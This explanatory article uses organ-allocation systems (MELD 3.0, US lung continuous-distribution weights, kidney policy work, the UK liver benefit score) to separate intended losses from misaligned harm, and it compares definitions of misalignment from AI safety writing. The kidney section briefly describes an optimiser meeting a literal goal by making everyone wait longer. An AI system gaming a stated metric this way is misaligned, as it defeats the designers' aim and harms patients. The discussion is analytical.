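# Telling intended losses from misaligned harm in AI systems that allocate scarce goods

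## How can an AI system harm people by working as intended?

Allocative AI is any AI system that ranks or selects people for a good when there isn't enough for everyone who needs it. Donor organs are the standard example, and intensive care beds can also become scarce during a severe epidemic. Hospitals and national health bodies have used explicit criteria to rank patients for such goods for decades. When a good is scarce, some people lose out even if every part of the system does what its designers wanted. Harm to a person is therefore an unreliable sign that something has gone wrong, although people who build and oversee AI systems tend to rely on it.

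Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients who need it. Ana is 58 and will probably die within a month without a transplant. Ben is 34 and can probably survive for a few months without one, though he may die before another suitable liver becomes available. With a transplant, he would live many more years than Ana would. The hospital would give the liver to Ana if it puts the sickest patient first, and to Ben if it tries to gain the most years of life. A coin toss would give them equal chances, but one of them would still go without a transplant.

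The same holds for larger numbers. With *n* people in need and *k* livers, one to a person, at least *n* − *k* people go without under any rule. A bad rule can raise that number by wasting organs. Kwong, Lake and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, the official US transplant statistics, that 11.6% of the livers recovered for transplant in 2024 were never transplanted. But even a rule that wasted no livers would leave some people to die whom a liver would have saved, so such a death does not by itself show a fault.

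### Waiting lists and triage protocols

A patient in the United States who needs an organ must first get a transplant hospital to accept them. Hospitals apply different criteria, so a patient whom one refuses may get onto another's list. According to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026), each hospital's list feeds into a national automated matching system. When a donor's organs are usable, an organ procurement organisation (which recovers organs from the dead) enters the details, and the system ranks possible recipients by priority. The organisation offers the organ to the first patient's surgical team, who have to decide quickly. If they decline, the offer moves to the next patient.

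The order for livers depends mainly on urgency. Since 2002 the US system has used the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score that estimates from a few blood tests how likely a patient is to die within about three months without a transplant. Blood type and distance from the donor also matter. Some patients, mostly people with liver cancer, get extra points because their blood tests understate their need.

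Kwong and colleagues report that 24,376 adults spent some time on the US liver list in 2024 and 15,246 left it. Of those who left, 68.0% had received a liver from a deceased donor and 3.2% from a living one. Another 6.3% had died and 6.1% had become too sick for the operation, about 1,900 people together. These totals can't tell us how many of the 1,900 lost out because there were too few livers and how many because of some fault in the ranking. Gaps between groups can't separate the two causes either. Adults with blood type AB received livers from deceased donors at a rate of 291.9 per 100 patient-years of waiting, against 110.6 for all adults. Because people with type AB blood can take an organ from a donor of any blood type, a good part of that gap would probably appear even under a faultless rule.

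An intensive-care triage protocol is a hospital's plan for when more patients need intensive care than it has beds or ventilators for. Details vary, but usually a doctor first checks whether intensive care could help the patient at all. Staff then score the patient, often by how badly the major organs are failing, to estimate the chance of survival. The score determines the patient's priority group. Beds go to the highest group first, with a tie-breaker for patients who score alike. Staff score everyone again after a fixed interval, and under some protocols a patient who fails to improve can lose the bed to someone else, whereas a surgeon never takes back a transplanted liver.

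Both are allocation rules, full procedures for turning facts about people into an order of priority, whether or not a computer runs them. The rule includes the human steps as well as the formula. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist quoted by ABC News, describes a 16-fold difference between US transplant centres in how quickly a patient gets a kidney. He attributes this partly to some surgeons having more experience with difficult organs and accepting more of them. A patient can therefore be high on the computer's list and still wait a long time because the local team keeps declining offers.

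### Objective, loss and baseline

The objective of an allocation rule is the quantity or set of aims that its designers want it to advance. For the liver, that might be the fewest deaths on the waiting list or the most years of life. Neither can be read directly from a patient's file, so designers choose a target variable, the measurable outcome that a model predicts. Death within three months, for example, stands in for urgency fairly well but indicates little about how long Ana or Ben would live after the operation, which is a problem only if the designers care about that. If they care about several things, they give each a weight, a number that sets how much one criterion counts relative to the others in a combined score.

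A person has a loss when they are worse off than they would have been if they had received the good. If Ana gets the liver instead of Ben, Ben has a loss, whatever the reason. Calling it a loss doesn't imply that anyone did wrong.

"Harm" is harder to define because it depends on a baseline, the situation with which a person's outcome is compared. Giving the liver to Ana harms Ben if the baseline is a world in which he gets it. If the baseline is a world without transplants, he is no worse off, and it is hard to see how the hospital has harmed him. If last year's rule would have put him first, he can complain that the change of rule harmed him. Formal definitions of harm also depend on the choice of baseline.

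The choice of baseline also matters for whole populations. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models a move from separate regional waiting lists to one pooled list. Pooling saves organs that would otherwise be wasted because no suitable patient is nearby, so in principle every region could gain. But a policy that treats all patients equally wherever they live can move so many organs out of a region with plentiful donors that its residents are worse off than they were with their own list. Okada treats this as a violation of the region's "participation constraint", which takes the old separate list as the baseline. A patient in a region short of donors could reasonably take equal treatment across the country as the baseline instead, and conclude that the separate lists had been harming people.

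A rule is legitimate if people have reason to accept it, or in fact do accept it, even when they lose by it. A rule can meet one of these conditions without the other. Ben's family may have good reason to accept the rule that favoured Ana and still reject it, and patients may accept a bad rule because they trust their doctors.

### Four explanations for one death

Say that Ana receives the liver and Ben dies waiting. An overseer who knows only this much cannot choose between at least four explanations, all invented here for illustration:

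1. An intended and acceptable loss: the national transplant body has adopted the rule that the patient likeliest to die soon comes first, the rule survives moral and legal challenge, and Ana is that patient.
2. An intended but unacceptable loss: the body has knowingly adopted the rule that university graduates come first, and only Ana has a degree.
3. A specification error: the body wants the patient likeliest to die soon to come first, but its model predicts days spent in hospital, and Ben, by now the sicker of the two, lives so far from a hospital that he seldom goes.
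4. An execution error: the rule and the model are sound, but a software fault drops the blood test that would have put Ben first.

An intended loss follows from a criterion the responsible body knowingly adopted before the decision. An acceptable loss is an intended loss whose criterion also withstands moral and legal challenge. Establishing whether a loss was intended requires evidence of what the body adopted, when, and whether its members understood it, while establishing whether it was acceptable requires arguing about the criterion itself. An official who tells Ben's family that the system worked as designed has addressed whether the loss was intended but has not defended the criterion. Accepting that answer would let the graduate rule escape scrutiny.

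The two remaining explanations both involve misaligned harm, a loss that occurs because the system departs from the aim its designers adopted. In a specification error, the formula, model or target variable fails to express that aim. In an execution error, a software fault or a person's action violates the adopted rule. Fixing either error would have saved Ben, but Ana would not have received the liver. Because one patient dies in every version, counting deaths is not enough to tell a good rule from a broken one.

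An error can also produce a ranking that somebody could have defended. A health service with overflowing wards might want to favour patients who spend many days in hospital. But nobody in the example made that choice, so Ben's death is still misaligned harm.

Engineering terms fit these cases quite closely. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, uses specification to mean defining how a system should behave, verification to mean checking that the system meets the specification, and validation to mean making sure that the specification meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society". Verification ought to catch the lost blood test. The hospital-days model went wrong at specification, and validation that compared its rankings with actual deaths would have a good chance of exposing the error. The graduate rule would pass verification. No one would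 have occasion to object to it until validation, and then only if the people in charge asked about society's needs as well as their own.

### Two senses of misalignment

In AI safety, "misalignment" generally means that a system departs from what people want of it. Writers use the word in two main senses, which Großmann (2026) separates in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*. In the first, a system is misaligned when its behaviour or objectives depart from a specified target, such as its developer's intentions. In the second, it is misaligned when it produces harmful outcomes for individuals or society.

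Much current research uses the first sense of alignment. *Singapore Consensus 2026* takes "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as its working definition, because scientists still know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes a narrower definition by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, under which unintended behaviour counts as misaligned only if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. By either standard, the sickest-first rule is aligned when it gives Ana the liver, and the graduate rule is equally aligned.

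The hospital-days model shows that "as intended" is ambiguous too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel (2020) points out that a system might align with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and that these are significantly different goals. The model is aligned with its instructions, because it predicts days in hospital as it was told to, but misaligned with the intention behind them. It also matters whose intentions count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists developers, users, specific communities and society as a whole, "depending on the context". The graduate rule matches the intentions of the transplant body and presumably conflicts with those of most patients, so whether it is aligned under this definition depends on whose intentions are used.

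European law contains something close to the departure sense. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death and the infringement of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft guide to reporting such incidents, describes a malfunction as a function that does not perform as intended, or a system that falls short of the performance its provider has documented. If a provider had documented the graduate rule honestly, the rule would not count as a malfunction. People harmed by it would have to rely on the word "incident", which the draft does not sharply distinguish from "malfunction".

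The outcome sense has the opposite problem. If harm to a person is enough to make a system misaligned, the sickest-first rule is misaligned because Ben dies, and a rule that saved Ben would be misaligned because Ana dies. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, also quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, call goals misaligned when they are "undesirable from a human perspective", but when two people need one liver, their perspectives conflict. Some researchers narrow the sense by requiring wrongdoing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of language models, a response counts as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical actions. A scoring formula has no malice, so it could count as misaligned only if its ranking were illegal or unethical. That test covers the graduate rule but probably misses the hospital-days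 model, which was an honest mistake.

### Harm for reasons the designers would not endorse

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) gives a more exact definition. It sorts the risks of AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In its short definition, misalignment is when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developers. To make "knowingly" precise, the paper calls behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. It is enough that researchers could detect it in the model's internal activity.

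A harm has an extrinsic reason when its cause lies in the circumstances. An example is a normally funny joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't said so. This kind of harm is a mistake. The example of misalignment closest to allocation is loan software that disproportionately rejects applicants from minority groups because some part of the model evaluates applicants differently based on their protected status.

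Ben's death raises three questions: whether the system's output harmed him, whether the reason lay inside the system, and whether the designers would endorse that reason. The hospital-days model is a clear case of misalignment, since the harm comes from the wrong target variable and the transplant body would not endorse it. The case of the lost blood test depends on where the result was lost. If it never reached the ranking system, the reason is extrinsic and the death is due to a mistake. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI system has only the digital records and misses what the doctors told one another aloud. If the software received the result and then dropped it, the reason is arguably intrinsic. If a surgeon ignored the list and skipped Ben, no output of the system harmed him. What a transplant overseer would call an execution error can therefore count as a mistake,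 misalignment, or neither under DeepMind's distinction.

Under the sickest-first rule, the output harmed Ben, the reason lay inside the system, and the designers endorse it, so this doesn't count as misalignment. That seems right, but the answers for the graduate rule are the same. If a bank's directors had wanted to turn minority applicants away, the loan software would not have been misaligned either. This is more a limit on the definition's use than a flaw in it. Shah and colleagues want to know whether developers can get a system to do what they mean, and the developers' own judgement is a sensible standard for that purpose, but it can't also be the standard for judging the developers.

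*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying the gap by treating norm-following and harm as independent. A system that holds rigidly to honesty may reveal a friend's secret, and one that breaks a norm of loyalty may expose a fraud. The paper reserves "misalignment" for behaviour that breaks the norm, does harm and comes with a self-interested justification. It calls harm from following a norm an important concern for AI safety but does not test for it, since the safe action in every dilemma it uses was designed to be the harmless one too. A waiting list for a scarce good offers no harmless action, so a system that follows the norm there routinely harms the people it passes over.

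### Fixing the intention before the outcome

The phrase "would not endorse" leaves open when the designers are asked. They may readily endorse the sickest-first rule while Ben is alive, but conclude that they never meant this to happen once he has died and his family is in the newspapers.

In November 2026, Großmann argued that this possibility threatens the idea of misalignment. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. This makes an intention easy to reconstruct after the event. Unless someone specifies the intention independently of the outcome, almost any harmful result can later pass as "unintended". Misalignment then becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that no evidence could count against. Harm is also a poor guide to misalignment,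 because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

Großmann proposes a remedy from negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system might well have been aligned, given the intentions and knowledge of that year. If Transformers later contributed to severe social harm, a test based on consequences would make the system misaligned in retrospect, and there is no obvious date to stop counting consequences.

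When the transplant body adopted the sickest-first rule for livers, it knew that patients like Ben would sometimes die because patients like Ana came first. It intended the rule, though no member wanted Ben to die. If the lack of such a wish made his death unintended, every death on every waiting list would be unintended too. The definition of an intended loss therefore refers to a criterion adopted beforehand, regardless of what anyone wished for.

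Hindsight can also work the other way, though this worries Großmann less. If journalists discovered the hospital-days model, the body might claim that it had always meant to favour patients who fill hospital beds, and so turn an error into a policy. A written aim that predates the decision makes both moves harder, and it makes outcomes useful again as evidence. If the known aim was to put the sickest first, a record of very sick patients repeatedly passed over is a reason to suspect the formula, the software or the staff.

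Negligence, however, depends on more than intentions. A court may find a person negligent for a harm they never considered if a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Suppose the transplant body could have learned in an afternoon that people in remote areas spend fewer days in hospital, but didn't check. It did not intend Ben's loss, but it bears some blame that a body facing an unforeseeable fault would not.

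Großmann uses the point about hindsight as a step towards arguing that alignment is not well defined, because human values vary, conflict and change. This is less of a problem for a liver transplant list than for a general-purpose chatbot, because a transplant body can write down its aim, and Großmann accepts that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. But the graduate rule is also narrow and well specified, and its designers could have set it years in advance.

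Objecting to that rule requires a standard that does not come from the people who wrote it. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025), a talk on the foundations of alignment, criticises intention-based accounts for giving AI systems too little guidance where there are multiple parties, and for resting on the wrong kind of justification. Elsewhere Gabriel argues that when AI operates in settings governed by norms of justice, it must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. It is hard to imagine how a transplant body could justify to Ben a preference for graduates. It has a serious justification for preferring the sickest, which is that Ana is worse off and has less time. Ben could answer that a person who dies at 34, his age, is worse off than one who dies at 58.

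## How do transplant systems write down who comes first?

Ana's claim to the liver rests on urgency, and Ben's rests on his age. *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) lists both among the principles for allocating scarce treatment. A lottery and first come, first served both treat people equally. Sickest first and youngest first both favour the worst-off, but they define the worst-off differently. A hospital that wants the greatest total benefit can try to save the most lives or the most years of life. The last principle on the list is social usefulness, which can mean favouring people whose work others need in an emergency, or people who have already given something, such as past organ donors.

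Each principle has an obvious fault when used alone. A lottery gives a patient who would gain six weeks the same chance as one who would gain thirty years. Waiting time favours people whose doctors referred them early, and sickest first ignores how long the patient will live afterwards. Persad and colleagues therefore combine several principles in their complete lives system, which gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40 and leaves out both waiting time and sickest first. Many transplant doctors would refuse to leave out sickest first. Even people who agree on the principles can disagree about how much weight each should get, and they have to settle that before they can rank patients.

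### Legal limits on the objective

In the United States the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. The OPTN's board can't choose any objective it likes. A regulation known as the Final Rule (42 CFR 121.8) requires allocation policies to rest on sound medical judgment and to seek the best use of donated organs. It also says what they must promote, in a clause that OPTN's *Proposal to Require Updates of Certain Clinical Factors Every 14 Days* quotes: policies must aim to avoid wasted organs and futile transplants, and to promote patients' access to transplants and the efficient placement of organs. (The proposal itself would have made hospitals refresh the test results of the most urgent lung patients at least every two weeks, since a ranking is only as good as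 the facts that go into it.)

According to the National Academies' *Saving More Lives and Enhancing Equity with Deceased Donor Organ Allocation Policies*, the regulation requires patients to be ranked by medical urgency, with allowance for machines that can keep some of them alive without a transplant. Dialysis can keep many people with failed kidneys alive for years, so a kidney policy can depart further from urgency than a liver policy can.

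The Final Rule also forbids basing a policy on where candidates live or which hospital has listed them, except as far as the medical and efficiency requirements make it necessary. A policy may therefore consider distance to avoid wasting a lung that would deteriorate on a long flight, but not to satisfy a region's claim to its own donors.

The graduate rule from the earlier example would probably fail the first test, because no medical judgment connects a degree with needing a liver. The rules at issue in most realistic disputes would pass it. The regulation lists aims without setting their relative weights, so it doesn't specify how many futile transplants the board may risk to prevent one death on the waiting list, or how much efficiency it may give up to spread organs more fairly.

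### Ranking livers by a single risk

The liver score, MELD, avoids most of these exchanges by measuring only urgency, and patients with higher scores come first. The current version, MELD 3.0, comes from a 2021 paper of that name by Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues, and the OPTN brought it into use in July 2023. For adults the formula is:

MELD 3.0 = 6 + 1.33 (if the patient is female)
+ 4.56 × ln(bilirubin)
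+ 9.09 × ln(INR)
+ 11.14 × ln(creatinine)
+ 0.82 × (137 − sodium)
− 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin)
+ 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin)
− 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine)

Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver doesn't clear, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, which often happens in advanced liver disease. Low sodium and low albumin (a protein the liver makes) are also signs of danger. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, doubling a result adds the same number of points whatever the starting value. The formula treats bilirubin, INR and creatinine below 1 as 1, and creatinine above 3 as 3. It uses lower and upper limits of 125 and 137 for sodium, and 1.5 and 3.5 for albumin. The final score is a whole number from 6 to 40.

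The first term gives women 1.33 extra points to correct for differences in creatinine. Muscle produces creatinine, and women on average have less muscle than men, so a woman can have a lower reading than a man whose kidneys work equally badly. Earlier versions of MELD therefore understated many women's risk of death. Suppose a woman has a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.6, sodium of 134 and albumin of 3.0. If her creatinine is 1.0 and that of a man in the same condition is 1.2, the difference lowers her score by nearly 1.9 points. The extra 1.33 points restore most of that. Version 3.0 also added albumin and lowered the ceiling on creatinine from 4 to 3, which reduces the advantage of patients with very high readings.

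Both before and after the revision, the OPTN wanted to rank patients by their risk of death. The older formula did this less accurately for women, so this inaccuracy was a specification error.

Ben's argument about his age, however, doesn't affect his ranking. The adult formula includes neither age nor an estimate of survival after the operation, although the United Kingdom's liver score includes such an estimate. If Ana has the higher MELD score and the two are otherwise equal, she comes first, and Ben loses out because the system's designers chose to measure only urgency.

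### Adding up several aims for lungs

Lung policy instead combines the competing aims into a single score. Older US systems sort candidates into classes with hard boundaries. The current kidney rules, for example, give the 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival priority for the best 20% of kidneys, and a candidate just outside that group gets none of this priority. In 2018 the OPTN began moving all organs to "continuous distribution", which replaces these classes with a single score out of 100 for each candidate. Lungs moved first, in March 2023.

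In OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), an attribute is a criterion such as urgency or blood type, and a rating scale sets how much preference candidates get within each attribute. The computer rates each candidate from 0 to 1 on every attribute, multiplies each rating by the attribute's weight, and adds up the results.

The lung weights changed in May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives both sets:

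| Attribute | Weight before | Weight now | Who gets the most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 | People likely to die soonest without a transplant |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 | People likely to live longest over five years |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 | Type O, who can accept the fewest donors |
| Antibodies | 5 | 4.72 | People whose immune systems rule out most donors |
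| Height | 5 | 4.72 | People whom few donors' lungs would fit |
| Childhood | 20 | 18.89 | Everyone under 18 when they joined the list |
| Past organ donation | 5 | 4.72 | Everyone who gave an organ while alive |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 | People whose hospital is near the donor's |

The score includes most of the principles in Persad and colleagues' list. It gives points for urgency, expected survival and youth, but none for waiting time. Past donors get a few points as a reward for their earlier contribution. The points for the three biological attributes are meant to give patients something like equal chances, by compensating those whose bodies make a match harder to find.

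The rating scales contain choices of their own. If a candidate aged 12 or over can expect to be alive for *d* of the next 365 days without a transplant, the urgency rating is

(25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

A candidate expected to live half a year without a transplant gets one-sixth of the points for urgency. The other five-sixths separate candidates who have less time than that, so the same difference in life expectancy changes the score far more among the sickest candidates than among healthier ones. The rating for survival after transplant is the expected days of life in the five years after the operation divided by 1,826, so it rises in a straight line. The curve for antibodies is steeper than the one for urgency, and someone incompatible with half of all donors gets only one-eleventh of the points.

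OPTN's lung allocation system gives every candidate under 18 the same large number of points for age, and gives adults none. An adult would have to be expected to live only about 24 days to earn as many points for urgency as a 17-year-old gets for age. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha proposed cutting the points for children to 15 and tapering them until about age 21, so that the advantage doesn't vanish at a birthday. An adult with days to live can beat a teenager in no immediate danger by more than 15 points on urgency alone, so Sinha goes too far in arguing that no adult could overcome even a 15-point lead. Sinha's objection to the sudden cutoff is stronger, especially since the system was meant to remove hard boundaries.

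### When one weight reverses the order

Two invented adults, Carla and Dev, need the same pair of lungs. Carla can expect to live 110 days of the next year without a transplant, or 1,278 days of the five years after one. Dev can expect 292 days without a transplant, or 1,461 after one. Both have blood type O and no other points for biology, and neither has donated an organ. Dev's hospital is 50 nautical miles from the donor's, and Carla's is 700.

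On the current distance scale, Dev's placement rating is 0.98 and Carla's is 0.55. The table uses that scale throughout. It raises the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 and reduces the other weights in proportion, so that the total stays at 100.

| Points for | Carla, weight 10 | Dev, weight 10 | Carla, weight 15 | Dev, weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 8.83 | 0.94 | 8.34 | 0.89 |
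| Survival after transplant | 17.50 | 20.00 | 16.53 | 18.89 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 5.50 | 9.80 | 8.25 | 14.70 |
| **Total** | **36.83** | **35.74** | **37.84** | **39.20** |

Carla gets the lungs if the weight is 10, and Dev gets them if it is 15. The order switches at about 12.2, with the same patients, donor, medical models and software. An engineer who checked the second calculation would find no faults. A board chose the weight, and that choice determines which patient goes without.

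The OPTN also replaced the distance scale when it raised the weight, which mattered about as much for these two patients. A hospital 1,000 miles away kept about 72% of the placement points under the old scales but keeps 25% under the new one. With the old scales and the old weight, Carla's and Dev's placement points differed by only 1.9. The new scale alone would have raised the difference to 4.3, and the new weight brings it to 6.45. Comparing only the two lists of weights would miss roughly half of the change.

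The forecasts are also too imprecise to support a lead as small as Dev's. If the survival model had given Carla 94 days instead of 110, she would have stayed ahead even under the new weight, and no model can predict one person's death to within two weeks. Transplant professionals from one OPTN region raised this problem in their comments on the kidney project, asking the committee to examine whether small differences in score are meaningful and whether some grouping of candidates might be necessary. Grouping would bring back the boundaries that continuous distribution removed. Without it, a tenth of a point can decide which of two people is saved, when it might be more honest to choose between them at random.

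### How a weight gets its number

For each organ, a volunteer committee of clinicians, patients and others drafts the policy. The lung committee chose the attributes for ranking candidates after long deliberation with people from across the transplant field, according to Valapour and colleagues. It also let anyone adjust the weights in a public online tool and see how the order of candidates changed, according to slides in the Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021).

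A tool like that shows who moves up on one list. To estimate how many people will die over a year, the committee needs a simulation, because each transplant changes who is still waiting when the next organ arrives. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* describes the usual kind, which steps through a series of events: patients join the list, their health changes, organs become available, and the program offers each organ down the list until a simulated hospital accepts. Running the same patients and organs through two policies gives an estimate of how each would affect every group, before any real patient is at risk. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data, runs these simulations for the OPTN. The proposal then goes out for public comment, and the board votes.

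In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues added a step for lungs, using optimisation and machine learning to explore the trade-offs between fairness and efficiency. This gave the committee more evidence than testing a few guesses would have. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that long ran the national matching system, expected the resulting policy to cut deaths on the waiting list by about 20%. Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, found that transplant rates had risen in the early data. However, the simulations had not predicted a fall in transplants for people with blood type O, which the OPTN corrected six months after the launch.

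On 20 November 2025 the board raised the placement weight for lungs to 15 by emergency action, departing from the usual order of steps. HRSA had found that organisations were increasingly offering lungs to people out of the official sequence, and that the rise coincided with the 2023 policy. When lungs are offered out of sequence, the ranking no longer decides who gets them. The board reasoned that shorter distances and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the sequence easier to follow. The change took effect on 7 May 2026, and HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) invited comments until 3 July. The change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

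The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, objected in a letter to HRSA that the board had apparently overridden its own lung committee's unanimous advice. The letter also argued that the problem had largely resolved itself and warned that early modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients, a warning one commenter repeated. Models from a Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University study, reported in the trade publication RT Magazine, suggest that the heavier weight on distance may displace nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates. The directors of Tampa General Hospital's lung programme pointed out that hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers.

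The board's reasoning has some merit, since a somewhat less fair ranking that people follow could serve patients better than a fairer one that they bypass. But the argument works only if people bypassed the ranking because of distance, and OPTN itself doesn't expect the change to end the practice. Its monitoring plan could help settle whether distance was the cause, because it separates the nine months before the change, when public attention to the problem had already grown, from the months after it. If out-of-sequence offers fell mostly in the earlier period, the new weight explains little of the decline.

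Carla would lose because of where her hospital is. The Final Rule allows this only as far as is needed to avoid waste, place organs efficiently and meet its other medical aims. Her loss would be intended, since the board knowingly adopted the weight before any decision about her, and the dispute is over whether that loss is acceptable.

### Searching for a kidney policy

The kidney committee has spent longer on its weights than the lung committee did, and has not yet put any into force. Temple (2025) describes the work in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*. In 2021 the committee asked the public to compare the importance of different attributes, and held focus groups with patients and organ recovery organisations. It used the answers to set initial weights for ten attributes, and SRTR simulated those weights in 2022.

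The committee then worked with researchers from MIT to write down the results it wanted and look for weights that would produce them. Before, it had picked weights first and then seen what happened. The committee wanted, for instance, to preserve access for patients with blood types O and B, and to give as much access as possible to people whose antibodies rule out nearly every donor. It also wanted kidneys, especially lower-quality ones, to travel short distances.

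One of these goals shows how hard it is to write an aim down. The committee wanted to "maximize median qualifying time at transplant", presumably so that kidneys would go to those who had waited longest. A policy could also meet the literal goal by making everyone wait longer. A committee member would see at once that this was wrong, but an optimiser works only from the number, so the other goals, such as keeping transplant rates up, have to rule out such policies.

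A search of this kind needs a fast simulator. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that the analytical tools for allocation policy had advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995. Suppose a program needs an hour to simulate one year of kidney allocation. Testing a thousand policies one after another would take about six weeks. A program that needed ten seconds would finish in under three hours. A committee could then ask what every other group would lose if a policy met a given goal and get an answer the same day, instead of submitting a handful of candidate policies and waiting for results.

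A fast simulation can still misrepresent how real hospitals behave. In September 2023 the board told the kidney committee to reduce the number of usable kidneys that are never transplanted, so the models had to predict when surgeons would refuse a kidney. SRTR tested nine combinations of models against past data. The best combination slightly underestimated the number of unused kidneys but tracked the differences between groups well. None could reliably simulate how long a kidney spends on ice, and a long time on ice is one of the main reasons surgeons refuse a kidney.

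A deeper difficulty is that a new policy changes behaviour. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that organ allocation is a game in which hospitals, clinicians and patients respond strategically to the rules. A simulator trained on how surgeons accepted organs under the old policy may therefore mislead the committee about the new one. This is a reason to watch a policy closely after launch, but only a weak reason to go without simulation, since the committee would then have to guess how surgeons will respond.

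The committee also considered letting the weights depend on the organ. Children and past donors would keep their high priority for good kidneys but lose it for the lowest-quality ones, which their surgeons would almost certainly decline. A more radical idea was to reverse the priority for waiting time when a kidney is hard to place, offering it first to people who have waited less. People who have waited longest are near the top of many lists, so they can be selective, and years of dialysis may have left them less able to cope with a difficult organ. The change could prevent some kidneys from being discarded, but someone would have to explain to a patient who had spent six years on dialysis why waiting longer had moved them down the list.

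Before the committee had settled these questions, HRSA paused all new work on continuous distribution from 1 July 2025 until the OPTN had dealt with out-of-sequence offers. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* explains that the practice affects every organ, so the OPTN should review the known problems with existing policies before it writes new ones. At the kidney committee's meeting that month, one member replied that the two efforts could continue at the same time and that continuous distribution would ease many of the same problems (OPTN, 2025). By November the committee had moved on to smaller projects, such as patient education.

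According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, from mid-2026, the pause still depended on completing the repairs, and a working group had delivered three draft proposals for them. The pause apparently remained in place in late 2026. Kidneys are still allocated under the older system of classes, and no patient has yet gained or lost one through any of the weights the committee tested.

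## When have transplant formulas caused losses that nobody chose?

Carla loses the lungs because a board voted for a weight in the allocation formula. Transplant bodies have also used formulas that pushed whole groups of patients down the list without anyone voting for that effect. The UK's liver score is one example, but people still disagree about whether its treatment of younger patients was an error or a choice.

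### A liver score that counts five years

Until 2018, livers in the UK went to transplant centres by geographic zone. Each centre then picked a patient by estimated need, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* by Allen, Taylor and colleagues. In November 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ allocation, set up a working group to find a better system. The group had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient registers, according to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). A year later the group proposed ranking patients by how much longer each could expect to live with a particular liver than without a transplant.

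The new scheme began on 20 March 2018. It covers most adults waiting for a planned transplant, but only for livers from donors who died a brain-stem death. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to a local centre, where doctors choose. For each liver in the national scheme, a computer makes two forecasts for every compatible patient and subtracts one from the other:

Transplant Benefit Score = days the patient can expect to live in the next five years with this liver − days the patient can expect to live in the next five years without a transplant

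The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Neither forecast can exceed five years (1,826 days). The current version of the formula uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood results, and six about the donor.

A score like this ought to favour the young, who have more years to gain. Applied to the records of 1,808 patients whom the Scottish transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023, supplemented with synthetic data, it did the opposite. These are the medians:

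| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Expected days without one | 263 | 861 |
| Benefit score | 1,317 | 706 |

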